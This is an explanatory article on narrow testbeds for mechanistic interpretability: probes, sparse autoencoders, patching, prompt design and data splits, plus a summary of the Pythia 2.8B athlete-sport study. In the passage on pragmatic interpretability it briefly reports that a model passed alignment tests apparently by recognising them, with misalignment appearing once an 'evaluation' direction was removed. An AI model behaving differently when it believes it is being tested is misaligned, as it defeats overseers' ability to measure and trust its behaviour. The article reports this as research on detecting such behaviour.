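# Narrow, hand-curated domains as testbeds for interpreting language models

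## What a narrow testbed is and why researchers build one

A narrow testbed is a small subject whose entities, rules and relations researchers know in advance. They use it to check claims about what happens inside a language model. Examples of such subjects include the players of three American sports and the positions of a board game. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the computations of trained neural networks as algorithms a person can follow.

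A language model given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" will usually continue with "basketball". It learned this in training, which adjusted a few billion numbers until the model predicted text well, and the fact is stored somewhere in those numbers. To answer, the model has to combine the separate words "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person, link that person to a sport, and carry the sport to the place where it produces its next word. How it does this is easier to study than most of what happens inside a model, because anyone can check whether the sport is right and researchers can substitute hundreds of other athletes for Jordan.

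### Inside the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and then revises these vectors layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as

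$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ comes from attention and $f_i^l$ from the MLP layer. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "Jordan" can take in something from "Michael". The MLP layer processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, and researchers call that running vector the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token: the residual stream at "Jordan" after layer 6 is one, and the output of the third MLP layer at the same token is another. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next word.

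Researchers search activations for features, meaning properties of the input that a person can name, such as "this text is French" or "this person plays basketball". A common working assumption is that a feature has a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which the property varies. The activation at "Jordan" should then have a large projection onto the basketball direction, and a baseball player's activation should have a small one.

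A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such directions. The researcher collects activations for many athletes, labels each activation $h$ with the athlete's sport, and fits a weight vector $w_s$ and a constant $b_s$ for each sport $s$, so that $w_s \cdot h + b_s$ is highest for the correct sport. If the probe also correctly classifies athletes left out of the fitting, a weighted sum is enough to read the sport from the activation. This doesn't show whether later layers of the model use that information. Rai and colleagues stress that probing establishes only a correlation, not a causal link.

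Concept directions are harder to find because most do not have a neuron to themselves. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Models appear to use this to store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

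A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes $f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function and the result is a list longer than $h$ with nearly all its entries at zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$. Training minimises

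$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(h)\|_1$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises the use of many entries at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without the second term the encoder could simply copy the activation, since it has more room than it needs. One entry of the dictionary is a latent. The procedure needs no labels, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, count among its attractions. It also means that when training ends there is no answer key for marking the latents.

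Patching and ablation test causation, which probes do not. In patching, the researcher runs the model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and stores every activation (the clean run), then does the same with a baseball player's name in place of Jordan's (the corrupt run). The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the one from the corrupt run. If the model's preference for "basketball" over "baseball" drops sharply, the answer depended on that component. The researcher can also put a clean activation into the corrupt run to test whether one component is enough to restore "basketball", at least in part.

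Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. The choice of replacement matters. Rai and colleagues cite an example in which a component's normal activations lie on a circle. Their average is at the centre, a value no real input would produce, so a drop in accuracy could come from the strange value rather than the missing information. Using a value from a similar prompt avoids most of this problem. Similar prompts are easy to find in a narrow testbed, because every athlete in another sport provides one.

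### Narrow inputs, narrow models, narrow dictionaries

Researchers apply the word "narrow" to the inputs, to the model or to the dictionary, and a finding means something different in each case.

A researcher using a curated prompt set leaves a general language model unchanged and narrows only its inputs. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with prompts about 1,500 athletes and Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researcher controls the wording and length of the prompts, the choice of names and the mix of right answers, and can apply a competence filter, which keeps only the prompts that the model already answers correctly. But the researcher has no control over the model itself, which learned about athletes in the same training that taught it French and Python. The activation at "Jordan" also carries whatever else the model associates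 with the name.

Researchers can also control the model by training a small one from scratch on a narrow corpus. Board games are a popular choice because a transformer trained only on game records cannot have learned anything from other sources, and an ordinary program can compute the exact position after every move. These positions provide a ground truth for evaluating the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. Karvonen and colleagues use board-game models to measure how well SAEs perform, and Zhang, in a thesis, scores individual latents against the known state of a game. No such complete description exists for a paragraph of newspaper prose. The drawback is that researchers are no longer studying a language model that anyone uses.

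Researchers can train a narrow dictionary on a general language model. They leave the model unchanged and train an SAE only on its activations for text from one domain, such as medicine, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) does. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and the paper argues that training on broad data uses most of them for the most common patterns, leaving few for the finer distinctions of a specialised field. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) has a similar aim, but it selects the features that belong to one domain, because many of the most active features reflect punctuation or formatting.

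*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that the latents a researcher finds depend on the data used to train the dictionary. A researcher might report, for example, that a model's representations of basketball and baseball are well separated. If the evidence comes from a curated prompt set, the claim holds for those prompts. If it comes from a small model trained only on sport, the claim applies to a network that had nothing else to store. If it comes from a dictionary trained only on sports data, that training might be part of the reason the split looks clean.

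### What narrowness buys

The main benefit of a narrow testbed is a known correct answer to check interpretations against. Rai and colleagues observe that it is hard to establish whether a feature exists in a model because there is usually no ground truth, so researchers rely on substitutes such as a probe's accuracy on unseen examples or an SAE's reconstruction error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later post from the Google DeepMind team, describes how the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and tracked progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction improved, but the team could not tell what the lower, though still substantial, error implied about the usefulness of the latents. It learned far more from tasks with a definite outcome. For instance, the team had predicted that probes built on a few SAE latents would perform better on unfamiliar data,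 and they mostly did not.

A well-chosen domain also offers many examples for each value of an attribute, which was one of the Google DeepMind team's reasons for picking athletes. Capital cities don't offer this, because each belongs to one country, so a probe for "Paris" has a single positive example and no others to test it on. With 1,500 athletes across three sports, each sport has 500 names on average, so a researcher can fit a probe on some of the basketball players and test it on the rest.

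A narrow domain also makes it easier to limit confounds, which are properties that vary along with the one under study. If the prompts about baseball players came from match reports and those about basketball players from encyclopedia entries, a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting the genre. Using the same sentence for every prompt and changing only the name rules that out. Other confounds remain, since names also carry information about language and country, but there are few enough to check each one.

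A narrow testbed also reduces the computation that experiments require, particularly for patching. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on 100 prompts takes over 100,000 runs, not counting tests of the connections between heads. Rai and colleagues describe a faster approximation called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. Exact experiments remain the standard for checking such estimates, and they stay practical when the prompts are short, the answer is one token and the model is no bigger than it has to be. The Google DeepMind team chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes.

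A narrow testbed lets a researcher follow one mechanism from end to end. If the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and the answer is a single token, the researcher can start from the score for "basketball", find the components that raised it, and trace their inputs back to the name. An open-ended request such as "write about Michael Jordan" has no comparable starting point.

### Depth first, and the doubts about it

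The Google DeepMind team justified its choice of athletes by arguing that it is often useful to "first understand a narrow instance of a phenomenon deeply" before seeking generality. The team wanted at least one case of superposition in the recall of facts that it could analyze in detail. It conjectured that other classes of fact work in a similar way, but said that testing this was not a focus of the work.

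A modest version of the argument seems right. One case traced in full can refute a general claim, and the results of broader surveys can be compared with it. The team presented its own work modestly, as a bottom-up complement to earlier top-down studies of factual recall, and its findings were fairly consistent with those studies. However, one case cannot show how common the mechanism is.

The same team warned that toy models can be highly misleading, and that a lesson from one is only useful to the extent that the toy resembles the real model. But it also noted that real models are full of confounders, and that nobody would choose to learn Newton's laws from a hurricane instead of billiard balls. The warning applies most to small models trained from scratch, where the whole network is a stand-in. A curated prompt set avoids that problem because it is run through a real language model, but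 the task may still be unrepresentative. For example, naming an athlete's sport depends almost entirely on memory, since the athlete's name gives hardly any clue, and a mechanism for retrieving memorised facts may be a poor guide to arithmetic or planning.

Sharkey and colleagues use the name "streetlight interpretability" for the wider habit of picking models and tasks on which existing methods already work, after the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Researchers can learn little about their methods from successes chosen this way. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, argues that the field should analyse problems that matter as well as toy problems that show how a method works. Whether a result from a small domain can apply elsewhere depends largely on what Rai and colleagues call universality, the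 extent to which similar features and mechanisms form in different models and tasks. Without that similarity, every model and every task needs its own large investigation.

Since 2023, the Google DeepMind team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work that researchers can validate on today's models, as its leader describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a concept direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

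This position still leaves room for narrow testbeds. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless, and it recommends more objective checking through "proxy tasks", which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger goal. The change is that it would choose these tasks by whether success would actually persuade the researcher that the larger goal had come closer. Naming athletes' sports probably meets that standard when the goal is to learn how models store facts, but it is much harder to see how it would when the goal is to find out whether a model behaves differently during testing.

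## How to choose a domain and write its prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model represents the fact that a tennis player is left-handed. The researcher picks 48 professionals, 12 for each combination of tour (men's or women's) and handedness (left or right), and writes five sentence templates with a gap for the name. Putting every name into every template gives 240 prompts. The study and its numbers are invented, but the players and the rules of tennis are real. The example is small enough to follow step by step, and a mistake at almost any step can later look like a discovery about the model.

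### Listing the players, attributes and rules

The first step is to write down what the domain contains. In tennis, the entities are the players. Each has attributes, such as tour, handedness and nationality, and some have relations to one another, such as being doubles partners or opponents in a final. Tennis also has rules, which determine what happens in a given situation.

Every attribute needs a definition that settles the awkward cases. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can only find concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to label. "Left-handed", for example, is ambiguous because some players write with one hand and play with the other. The researcher defines it by the hand that holds the racket for a forehand, and leaves out the few players who hit forehands with both hands.

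The answer key also needs checking. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a physics question that asked for the muon's half-life, while the answer key gave its mean lifetime, which is 44% longer. A model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong. A second check of the key caught the mistake, which no probe could have revealed.

Attributes also differ in how easily a model can guess them. A first name such as Martina makes a player's tour almost certain, but hardly any name hints at which hand the player uses. A model that gives the right tour may have only inferred it from the name, so handedness is the better test of memory, and tour is useful as a comparison.

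Rule concepts test whether the model can apply a condition to a situation. A let is a serve that touches the net but still lands in the correct service box, and the server takes it again. A double fault is two failed serves in a row, which cost the server the point. A tie-break is a special game that decides a set when each side has won six games. The researcher can write a prompt for each one and then change a single word so that the rule no longer applies:

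| Concept | Prompt | Expected next word | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let | The first serve clipped the net and landed inside the service box. This is called a | let | inside → outside | fault |
| Double fault | The second serve landed in the net. This is called a | double | second → first | fault |
| Tie-break | At six games all, the players begin a | tie-break | six → five | an ordinary game |

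"Let" is also a common English verb, so an activation at the word may mostly reflect its everyday meaning. A researcher who reads activations there should add sentences such as "She let the ball bounce" for comparison. The prompts in the table avoid this problem by describing the situation and leaving the model to supply the term.

### Checking that the model knows the subject

A few dozen plain questions are enough for a first check of a domain. Kazei wanted to find out whether a small model's activations just before it starts to answer show that it is about to refuse or give a false answer. An early version of the question set included sport questions about the winners of baseball's World Series, American football's Super Bowl and the Grand Slam tennis tournaments. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, got none of the 26 right, including 10 that Kazei had classed as well known.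 It gave 23 wrong answers and refused three times. When asked who won the men's title at the 2023 French Open, it said Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the final, but Djokovic won the title that year.

Kazei dropped sport because training a probe for correct answers requires some correct answers. The final set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, and the model answered 30% of them correctly.

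The pilot was small, and a score of 0 out of 26 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, but it was large enough for that decision. The score does not show that small models fail at every question about sport. Pythia 2.8B could name the sport of 1,500 athletes, which is a different task from naming the winner of an event in a given year. Similarly, a model may associate Rafael Nadal with tennis but be unable to name the hand he plays with. The pilot therefore has to use the same question as the testbed.

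### The competence filter and lucky guesses

Most models will know only part of the list. Researchers usually apply a competence filter, keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly, because a wrong answer cannot show how a model retrieves the right one. But the filter also lets lucky guesses through. The Google DeepMind team, whose athletes each played one of three sports, noted that if the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 of them would pass.

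How much this matters depends on the number of guesses at the start. Take an invented list of 2,100 athletes, of whom the model knows 1,200 and guesses the other 900. All 1,200 known athletes pass, and so do 900 / 3 = 300 of the guessed ones. The filtered list has 1,500 athletes, and 300 / 1,500 = 20% of them are people about whom the model has stored nothing relevant. The model's accuracy on this list is 100%, so the score gives no warning. With $K$ known entities, $G$ guessed ones and $m$ equally likely answers, the lucky share of the filtered list is

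$$\frac{G/m}{K + G/m}$$

Handedness has only two answers, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the researcher starts with 60 left-handed and 60 right-handed players, and the model knows the handedness of half of each group. If it guesses left and right equally often for the other 60, it will get about 30 of them right by chance. About 90 players then pass the filter, and a third of them are players whose handedness the model doesn't know.

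A model might instead answer "right" whenever it does not know, which is a reasonable guess because most players are right-handed. Then all 30 unknown right-handers pass and all 30 unknown left-handers fail. The model guessed the answer for half of the remaining right-handers but for none of the remaining left-handers. A probe trained on this list could score well by separating famous players from obscure ones, without any information about handedness.

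A confidence threshold removes many of the lucky guesses. The Google DeepMind team kept an athlete only if the model put more than 50% of its probability, over the full vocabulary, on the correct sport. A model that guesses evenly among three sports gives each at most 33%, so the athlete is dropped. With two possible answers, an even guess can come close to 50%, so the tennis researcher would want a stricter limit, perhaps 80%.

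A probability threshold cannot distinguish knowledge from a confident default answer. If the model gives "right" a probability of 85% for every unfamiliar player, the right-handers among them still pass. The researcher can measure this default by putting made-up names into the same templates, and then keep only real players for whom the correct answer is clearly more probable than it is for the made-up names. Kazei's excluded questions illustrate that confident wording is weak evidence of knowledge. The false answer about the French Open had an average probability of roughly 92% per token, although that figure covers every word of a fluent sentence, not just the name.

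The filter also favours easy prompts, which may behave differently from hard ones. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures such a shift in research on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reaches its answer. In 1,000 pieces of reasoning by GLM-5.3, the faithfulness score was 0.507 overall and 0.581 among those that ended in a correct answer, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gap arose partly because the correct cases contained fewer steps on which the experimenters could intervene. For two of the other three models that made mistakes, the gap was small enough to be chance, so the size of the bias has to be measured each time. A simple way is to run the main analysis with and without the filter.

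Filtering also makes models harder to compare, because each model ends up with its own list of prompts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) compares GPT-2 with the larger Pythia-6.9B, testing each on the prompts it could answer. The paper suggests that GPT-2's list contained more prompts that needed no factual recall, since the larger model can recall harder facts. This is a conjecture, but an easy precaution is to compare the two models only on prompts that both answer correctly.

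### Correct answers that do not come from recall

Even a confident, correct answer may not come from a stored fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored where Lindgren was born, or only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

They examined 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Earlier researchers had used these prompts to work out where models store facts. In 510 of them (42%), the answer could have come from a shortcut. The wording of the prompt favoured the answer in 335 cases, the person's name did in 155, and both did in 20. About 365 prompts concerned subjects whose Wikipedia pages had so few readers that the model had probably not memorised the fact,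 and roughly half of these were also among the 510. That left about 478 prompts (40%) with a popular subject and no detected shortcut. Some of those could still be guesses, since CounterFact words each fact only one way and therefore can't be used to check whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

To study the cases separately, Saynova and colleagues built new prompt sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They used seven relations, such as place of birth and country of citizenship, with at least five templates for each. They avoided relations in which the answer often overlaps with the subject's name, or in which a few answers dominate. They then sorted prompts into four groups:

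- **Exact recall:** the subject has more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, the answer is correct and among the model's top three predictions for at least five templates, and no shortcut filter applies.
- **Heuristics:** the subject is made up, so the model cannot have memorised anything about it, but the same answer still appears in the top three for at least five templates and exactly one type of shortcut explains it.
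- **Guesswork:** the subject is obscure and the answer appears in the top three for only one template.
- **Generic text:** the prompt is the start of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a fact.

The three shortcut filters are simple enough to copy. The first checks whether the subject's name contains the answer. The second prompts the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and checks whether the answer is among its top ten predictions. The third replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checks whether the answer still ranks in the top ten.

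Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing, a form of patching in which the researcher adds noise to the subject's name, restores one activation at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. For heuristics, no position was decisive. Guesses and generic text depended mostly on late layers at the last token of the prompt.

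A mixture of 330 recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts again gave the pattern for exact recall, even though only a third of the prompts were recall prompts. An average over a filtered prompt set can therefore show a mechanism that most of the prompts do not use. In another test, blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text.

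The filters sort the prompts imperfectly. They detect only that a shortcut was available, so the model may have answered some of the 510 prompts without using one. The team also found shortcuts that its filters had missed, and its results changed when it looked at low-probability predictions. Still, the groups differ enough that a researcher who wants to study recall should not rely on correct answers alone.

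In the tennis study, testing made-up names would probably quickly reveal the flaw in asking which tour a player is on. If the model puts an invented player named Martina on the women's tour, it can answer the question without knowing any real player.

### Writing the templates

The researcher now writes the five templates:

1. The tennis player [name] holds the racket in the
2. On the tennis court, [name] plays forehands with the
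3. Tennis fans know that [name] serves with the
4. In tennis matches, [name] swings the racket with the
5. Sports reporters often mention that [name] plays tennis with the

All the prompts end in "the", so the next word should be "left" or "right" and the researcher has only two probabilities to compare. Longer answers are harder to score because the model may split them into several tokens. For example, Saynova and colleagues had to accept any Llama 2 prediction that had more than three characters and matched the start of the right answer.

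The templates contain no pronouns, because "her racket" would reveal that the player is on the women's tour. They also don't mention tournaments or playing surfaces, because a word like "clay" could favour Nadal, who plays left-handed, and so favour the answer "left". *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such links can affect an answer. In one example, a model has to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions a record label that fits both and a band that rules out Clapton, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it links the label more strongly with him. In tests on questions about scientists, neutralising one keyword considerably changed the model's preference between the two candidates, whether its original answer had been right or wrong.

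Some templates give away the answer. Saynova and colleagues found CounterFact prompts such as "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice", which a model can complete with "hockey" without knowing anything about X. For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, adding noise to the subject's name made the correct answer more probable. Eight others contained the word "not", so the completion counted as correct was false.

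Many models also perform better when the prompt begins with a worked example. The example can bias the answers, which is why the Google DeepMind team used a golfer for a task whose possible answers were baseball, basketball and football. Handedness has no neutral third answer, so the tennis researcher could give one left-handed and one right-handed example and reverse their order in half of the prompts.

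### Pairs that differ in one property

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the property under study. The rule prompts in the table are close to this ideal, since "inside" and "outside" are the only words that change. With $n$ such pairs, the researcher can estimate a concept direction by averaging the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

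Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the prompts in pair $i$ with and without the property. Anything the two prompts share cancels out. The sign of $v \cdot h$ then indicates which side of the concept a new activation $h$ leans towards. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes this recipe in its instructions for an AI agent that examines other models. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that carries the concept, and marks that word so that the software reads the activation there.

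Activations at the changed words, "inside" and "outside", would differ simply because the words do, even in a model trained on no text about tennis, so a difference there doesn't show that the model has learned the rule. Reading at the final "a" is a better test, because that word is the same in both prompts and any difference must have come from earlier in the sentence. The difference could still be about location in general, so the researcher needs several kinds of let and fault, described in different words.

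Names do not allow true minimal pairs. Replacing Rafael Nadal with Roger Federer changes the playing hand, but also the nationality, the language of the name and any other associations the model has with only one of them. The researcher can only match players as closely as possible, for example by tour, period and fame, and rely on the remaining differences averaging out over many pairs.

To gain more control, Tong and colleagues invented 50 mirrored pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in one. They then trained existing models further on these facts. When they made one shared fact more frequent for one person, they reversed the assignment for the other. This design removes differences in fame and nationality, but because the model learns the facts in a short extra round of training, it may not store them the way it stores facts about real players.

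### Balancing the list

A list drawn from the rankings would contain few left-handers. If 8 of the 48 players were left-handed, a rule that always answered "right-handed" would be correct for 40 of them, or 83%. A probe with 85% accuracy would look impressive despite having learned almost nothing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on left-handers and the accuracy on right-handers, makes this problem visible because the rule would score only 50% (100% on right-handers and 0% on left-handers). But with only 8 left-handers, the estimate for that group would be very rough, so it is better to look for more of them.

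The list needs equal numbers of players in each combination of handedness and tour, not just equal totals. Suppose it has 24 left-handers and 24 right-handers, but 20 of the left-handers play on the men's tour and 20 of the right-handers play on the women's tour. A probe that detects only the tour would then get handedness right for 40 of the 48 players, which is 83% again. With 12 players in each of the four combinations, knowing the tour would not help predict handedness.

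Question sets often combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training ended. The model then gets nearly all the older questions right and nearly all the newer ones wrong, so a probe for correctness may only detect the date. To separate correctness from date, Kazei added 153 obscure questions about older facts, which the model was likely to get wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data. The model answered a third of them correctly.

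Sometimes a gap appears only after the model has produced its outputs. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) studied a model that splits biographies into separate claims and sometimes changes or adds facts. One planned comparison, between claims that contradicted the biography and claims that added to it, was unusable because 157 of the 158 additions came from the same version of the texts. A probe could have separated the two groups by text version alone.

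A researcher cannot balance every property. Balancing the tennis design across two periods and three regions as well would turn its 4 cells into 24, with two players in each. For the properties left unbalanced, the researcher can measure how well they predict the property being studied. Kazei did this by training simple classifiers on the text of the questions and on labels such as subject and difficulty, without the model's activations.

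A probe predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, 12.4 points better than always predicting the more common outcome. But the best classifier without activations reached 80.0%, and the remaining 2.4-point difference was within the variation between test groups. The probe's advantage was 7.4 points when distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, which is better evidence that the activations contained extra information. For tennis, the equivalent baseline would predict a player's handedness from nationality, name length and number of Wikipedia views.

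### Fixing the token to read

The researcher also has to choose which token to read the activations from. For facts about a person, this is often the last token of the name, as in the athletes study, because at "Serena" the model has not yet processed "Williams". A fixed position doesn't work because names differ in length, so the fourth token might be part of the surname in one prompt and a verb in another.

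This choice is why the five templates above have different openings. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a name cannot depend on the words after it. If all five templates started with the name, the activation at "Nadal" would be identical in all five, and the 240 prompts would yield only 48 different activations.

The main alternative, which Kazei used, is the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has processed the whole question but has not started its answer. The model also uses the activation there to choose its next word, so a probe that reads "left" from it may be detecting the word the model is about to produce. The same result at the name would be stronger evidence that the model links the hand to the player.

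Many models expect a special marker at the beginning of the text, and some programs insert it twice. Yen lists this among the errors that can change the conclusions of a probing study.

### Splitting the data

If the probe's test set is 48 prompts drawn at random from the 240, almost every player in it will also appear in the training set. Each player appears in five prompts, and the chance that a given test prompt has none of the player's other four in the training set is about 1 in 740. The probe can therefore learn the handedness of each of the 48 players by name, and it would score well even if handedness had no common direction.

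A control task reveals leakage between the training and test prompts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers assign random labels to words and train the same kind of probe on them, because a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising word identities. In the tennis study, each player would get a random "hand" that stays the same in all five templates. If a probe can predict these random labels on the test prompts, the split is leaking.

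The remedy is to split the data by player, training on 36 players and holding out all the prompts for the other 12, three from each cell. Accuracy on the training players has little value, because 36 players in a space of around 2,000 dimensions are easy to separate under almost any labelling.

If the probe gets 11 of the 12 held-out players right, its accuracy is 92%, but the 95% interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. Five sentences about Nadal are not five independent tests of whether the probe can recognise a left-hander, so treating the players' 60 prompts as independent would make the interval too narrow (82% to 97% for 55 correct). Yen allows for this by resampling whole people when computing intervals. This made hardly any difference in that study, because 67 positive examples came from 63 people, but it would matter far more with five prompts per player.

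Cross-validation makes better use of a short list. The researcher divides the players into four groups of 12 and trains four probes, testing each on the group left out of its training, so each of the 48 players is tested once. A total of 44 correct would have a confidence interval of roughly 80% to 98%. The researcher should also choose the layer and token using only the training players. Trying 5 token positions in each of 32 layers means training 160 probes. A probe with no better than random accuracy gets at least 11 of 12 players right about once in 315 attempts, so there is a fair chance that at least one of 160 such probes would score that well.

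Different names can also leak information from the training set to the test set. The researcher reads the activation at the surname, which Venus and Serena Williams share, so they belong on the same side of the split. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this problem with ordinary words in a study of how the small model Pythia-160M represents categories in its output vocabulary. In the original split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set. Keeping variants on the same side lowered the median balanced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841, so most of the result remained.

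Splitting relations into training and test sets discards more data, because each example involves two entities. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) removes every word pair with one member in the training set and the other in the test set. If the pair "body" and "leg" is in training, "bodies" and "legs" cannot appear in the test. With 36 training players and 12 test players, this rule would remove 432 of the 1,128 possible pairs, or 38%.

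Minimal pairs also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Yen trained a probe on examples that came in two versions with opposite labels. When a random split separated the versions, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, because each test example was nearly identical to a training example with the opposite label. Keeping the versions together raised accuracy to 0.56. This leakage makes a probe look worse than it is, so people who expect leaks only to inflate scores can easily miss it.

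The rule concepts need a different split because there are only three, and holding one out would leave the probe with no examples of it. Instead, the researcher holds out situations, training the probe on some descriptions of lets and faults and testing it on others with different vocabulary. The player templates can be split in the same way, by training on four and testing on the fifth with new players. Passing these tests shows that the probe works across players and wordings within tennis, but transfer to a held-out domain, such as badminton, needs a separate test.

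## The study of athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

In December 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team broke the process into three steps: the model joins the parts of the athlete's name, looks up the person and reads out the sport. The team could not explain how the neurons carry out the lookup.

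### The athletes and the prompt

The team took several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players who passed its competence filter. Each prompt began with the line "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team guessed that the worked example prompts the model to answer with a sport and hardly affects how the model looks up the athlete. Without the example, the model often predicted "his" or "her" as the next word.

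Because of the filter, the unmodified model gives the correct sport for all 1,500 athletes. When the team removed or simplified part of the model, its accuracy therefore measured how much of its existing knowledge survived. This measure doesn't cover athletes whose sports the model hadn't learned, and some athletes may have passed the filter through lucky guesses.

Half of an athlete's name usually isn't enough to identify the sport, so the model has to respond to the combination of both halves, a logical AND. The team expected such combinations to involve superposition.

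### Reading out the sport

The team worked backwards from the answer, starting with the components that directly change the scores for the three sports at the last token, "of". It used path patching, which replaces a component's value only along its direct path to the final scores, so all the other components still receive the original value. For example, with a clean prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan and a corrupt one about the baseball player George Brett, the team measured how much the replacement changed the gap between the scores for "basketball" and "baseball".

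Only a few components mattered, and several of them were attention heads. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own weights for choosing positions in the text and copying information from them. The heads with the largest effect mostly attended from "of" to the last token of the athlete's name. Their output changed the scores without further processing, so the sport must already have been present at the name.

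The most important attention head was head 20 in layer 16, or L16H20. It copies the sport from the name to the end of the prompt. It also operates at the name, and the next five most important heads get much of their effect from its output there. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players and L22H17 only for basketball players, though L22H17 also mattered for some baseball players.

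The team then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a short formula. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the last token of the name and $\bar{h}$ its average over the athletes. The matrix $W_{OV}$ describes what L16H20 writes when it attends to a position, and $u_s$ is the vector from which the model computes its final score for the word $s$. The score for each sport is then

$$z_s = u_s^\top W_{OV}(h - \bar{h})$$

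and the predicted sport is the one with the highest score. This is a linear probe whose weights come from the model itself. It classified 98% of the athletes correctly. Some of the missing 2% arises because the formula always reads the last token of the name, whereas L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier one. The team suspects that a long name can identify an athlete before its final token.

### Why the source of a probe's weights matters

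For much of the project, the team used an ordinary trained probe, a logistic regression on the residual stream at the last name token. It had good accuracy on held-out athletes by layer 6, which was enough to show that something worth studying happened in the first few layers. The team later returned to the analysis of L16H20 to make the work more rigorous.

A trained probe is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the model might not use the direction the probe found. The probe can also overfit easily, because the residual stream of Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, which is more than the number of athletes.

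The probe built from L16H20 avoids most of these problems because nobody fitted its weights to the athletes' sports. Only the average $\bar{h}$ comes from the athlete data, and computing it requires no labels. The model also applies the probe's direction when it produces its answer, and path patching had separately shown that this head affects the answer. The probe needs no training set, so all 1,500 athletes remain available for further analysis.

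This advantage depends on how the researcher finds the head. It would be quicker to build such a probe from every head and keep the most accurate one. The team warned that this makes overfitting more likely, since one of many heads may score well by chance. Some heads also copy whatever token they attend to, so they make good probes for that token even when they play no part in the task.

A researcher can strengthen the case for a trained probe by changing the activation only along the directions the probe reads and checking whether the model's answer changes. The team considered probes an underrated tool for this reason. Once a direction has passed this test, the researcher can study how the earlier layers produce it without having to study the rest of the model.

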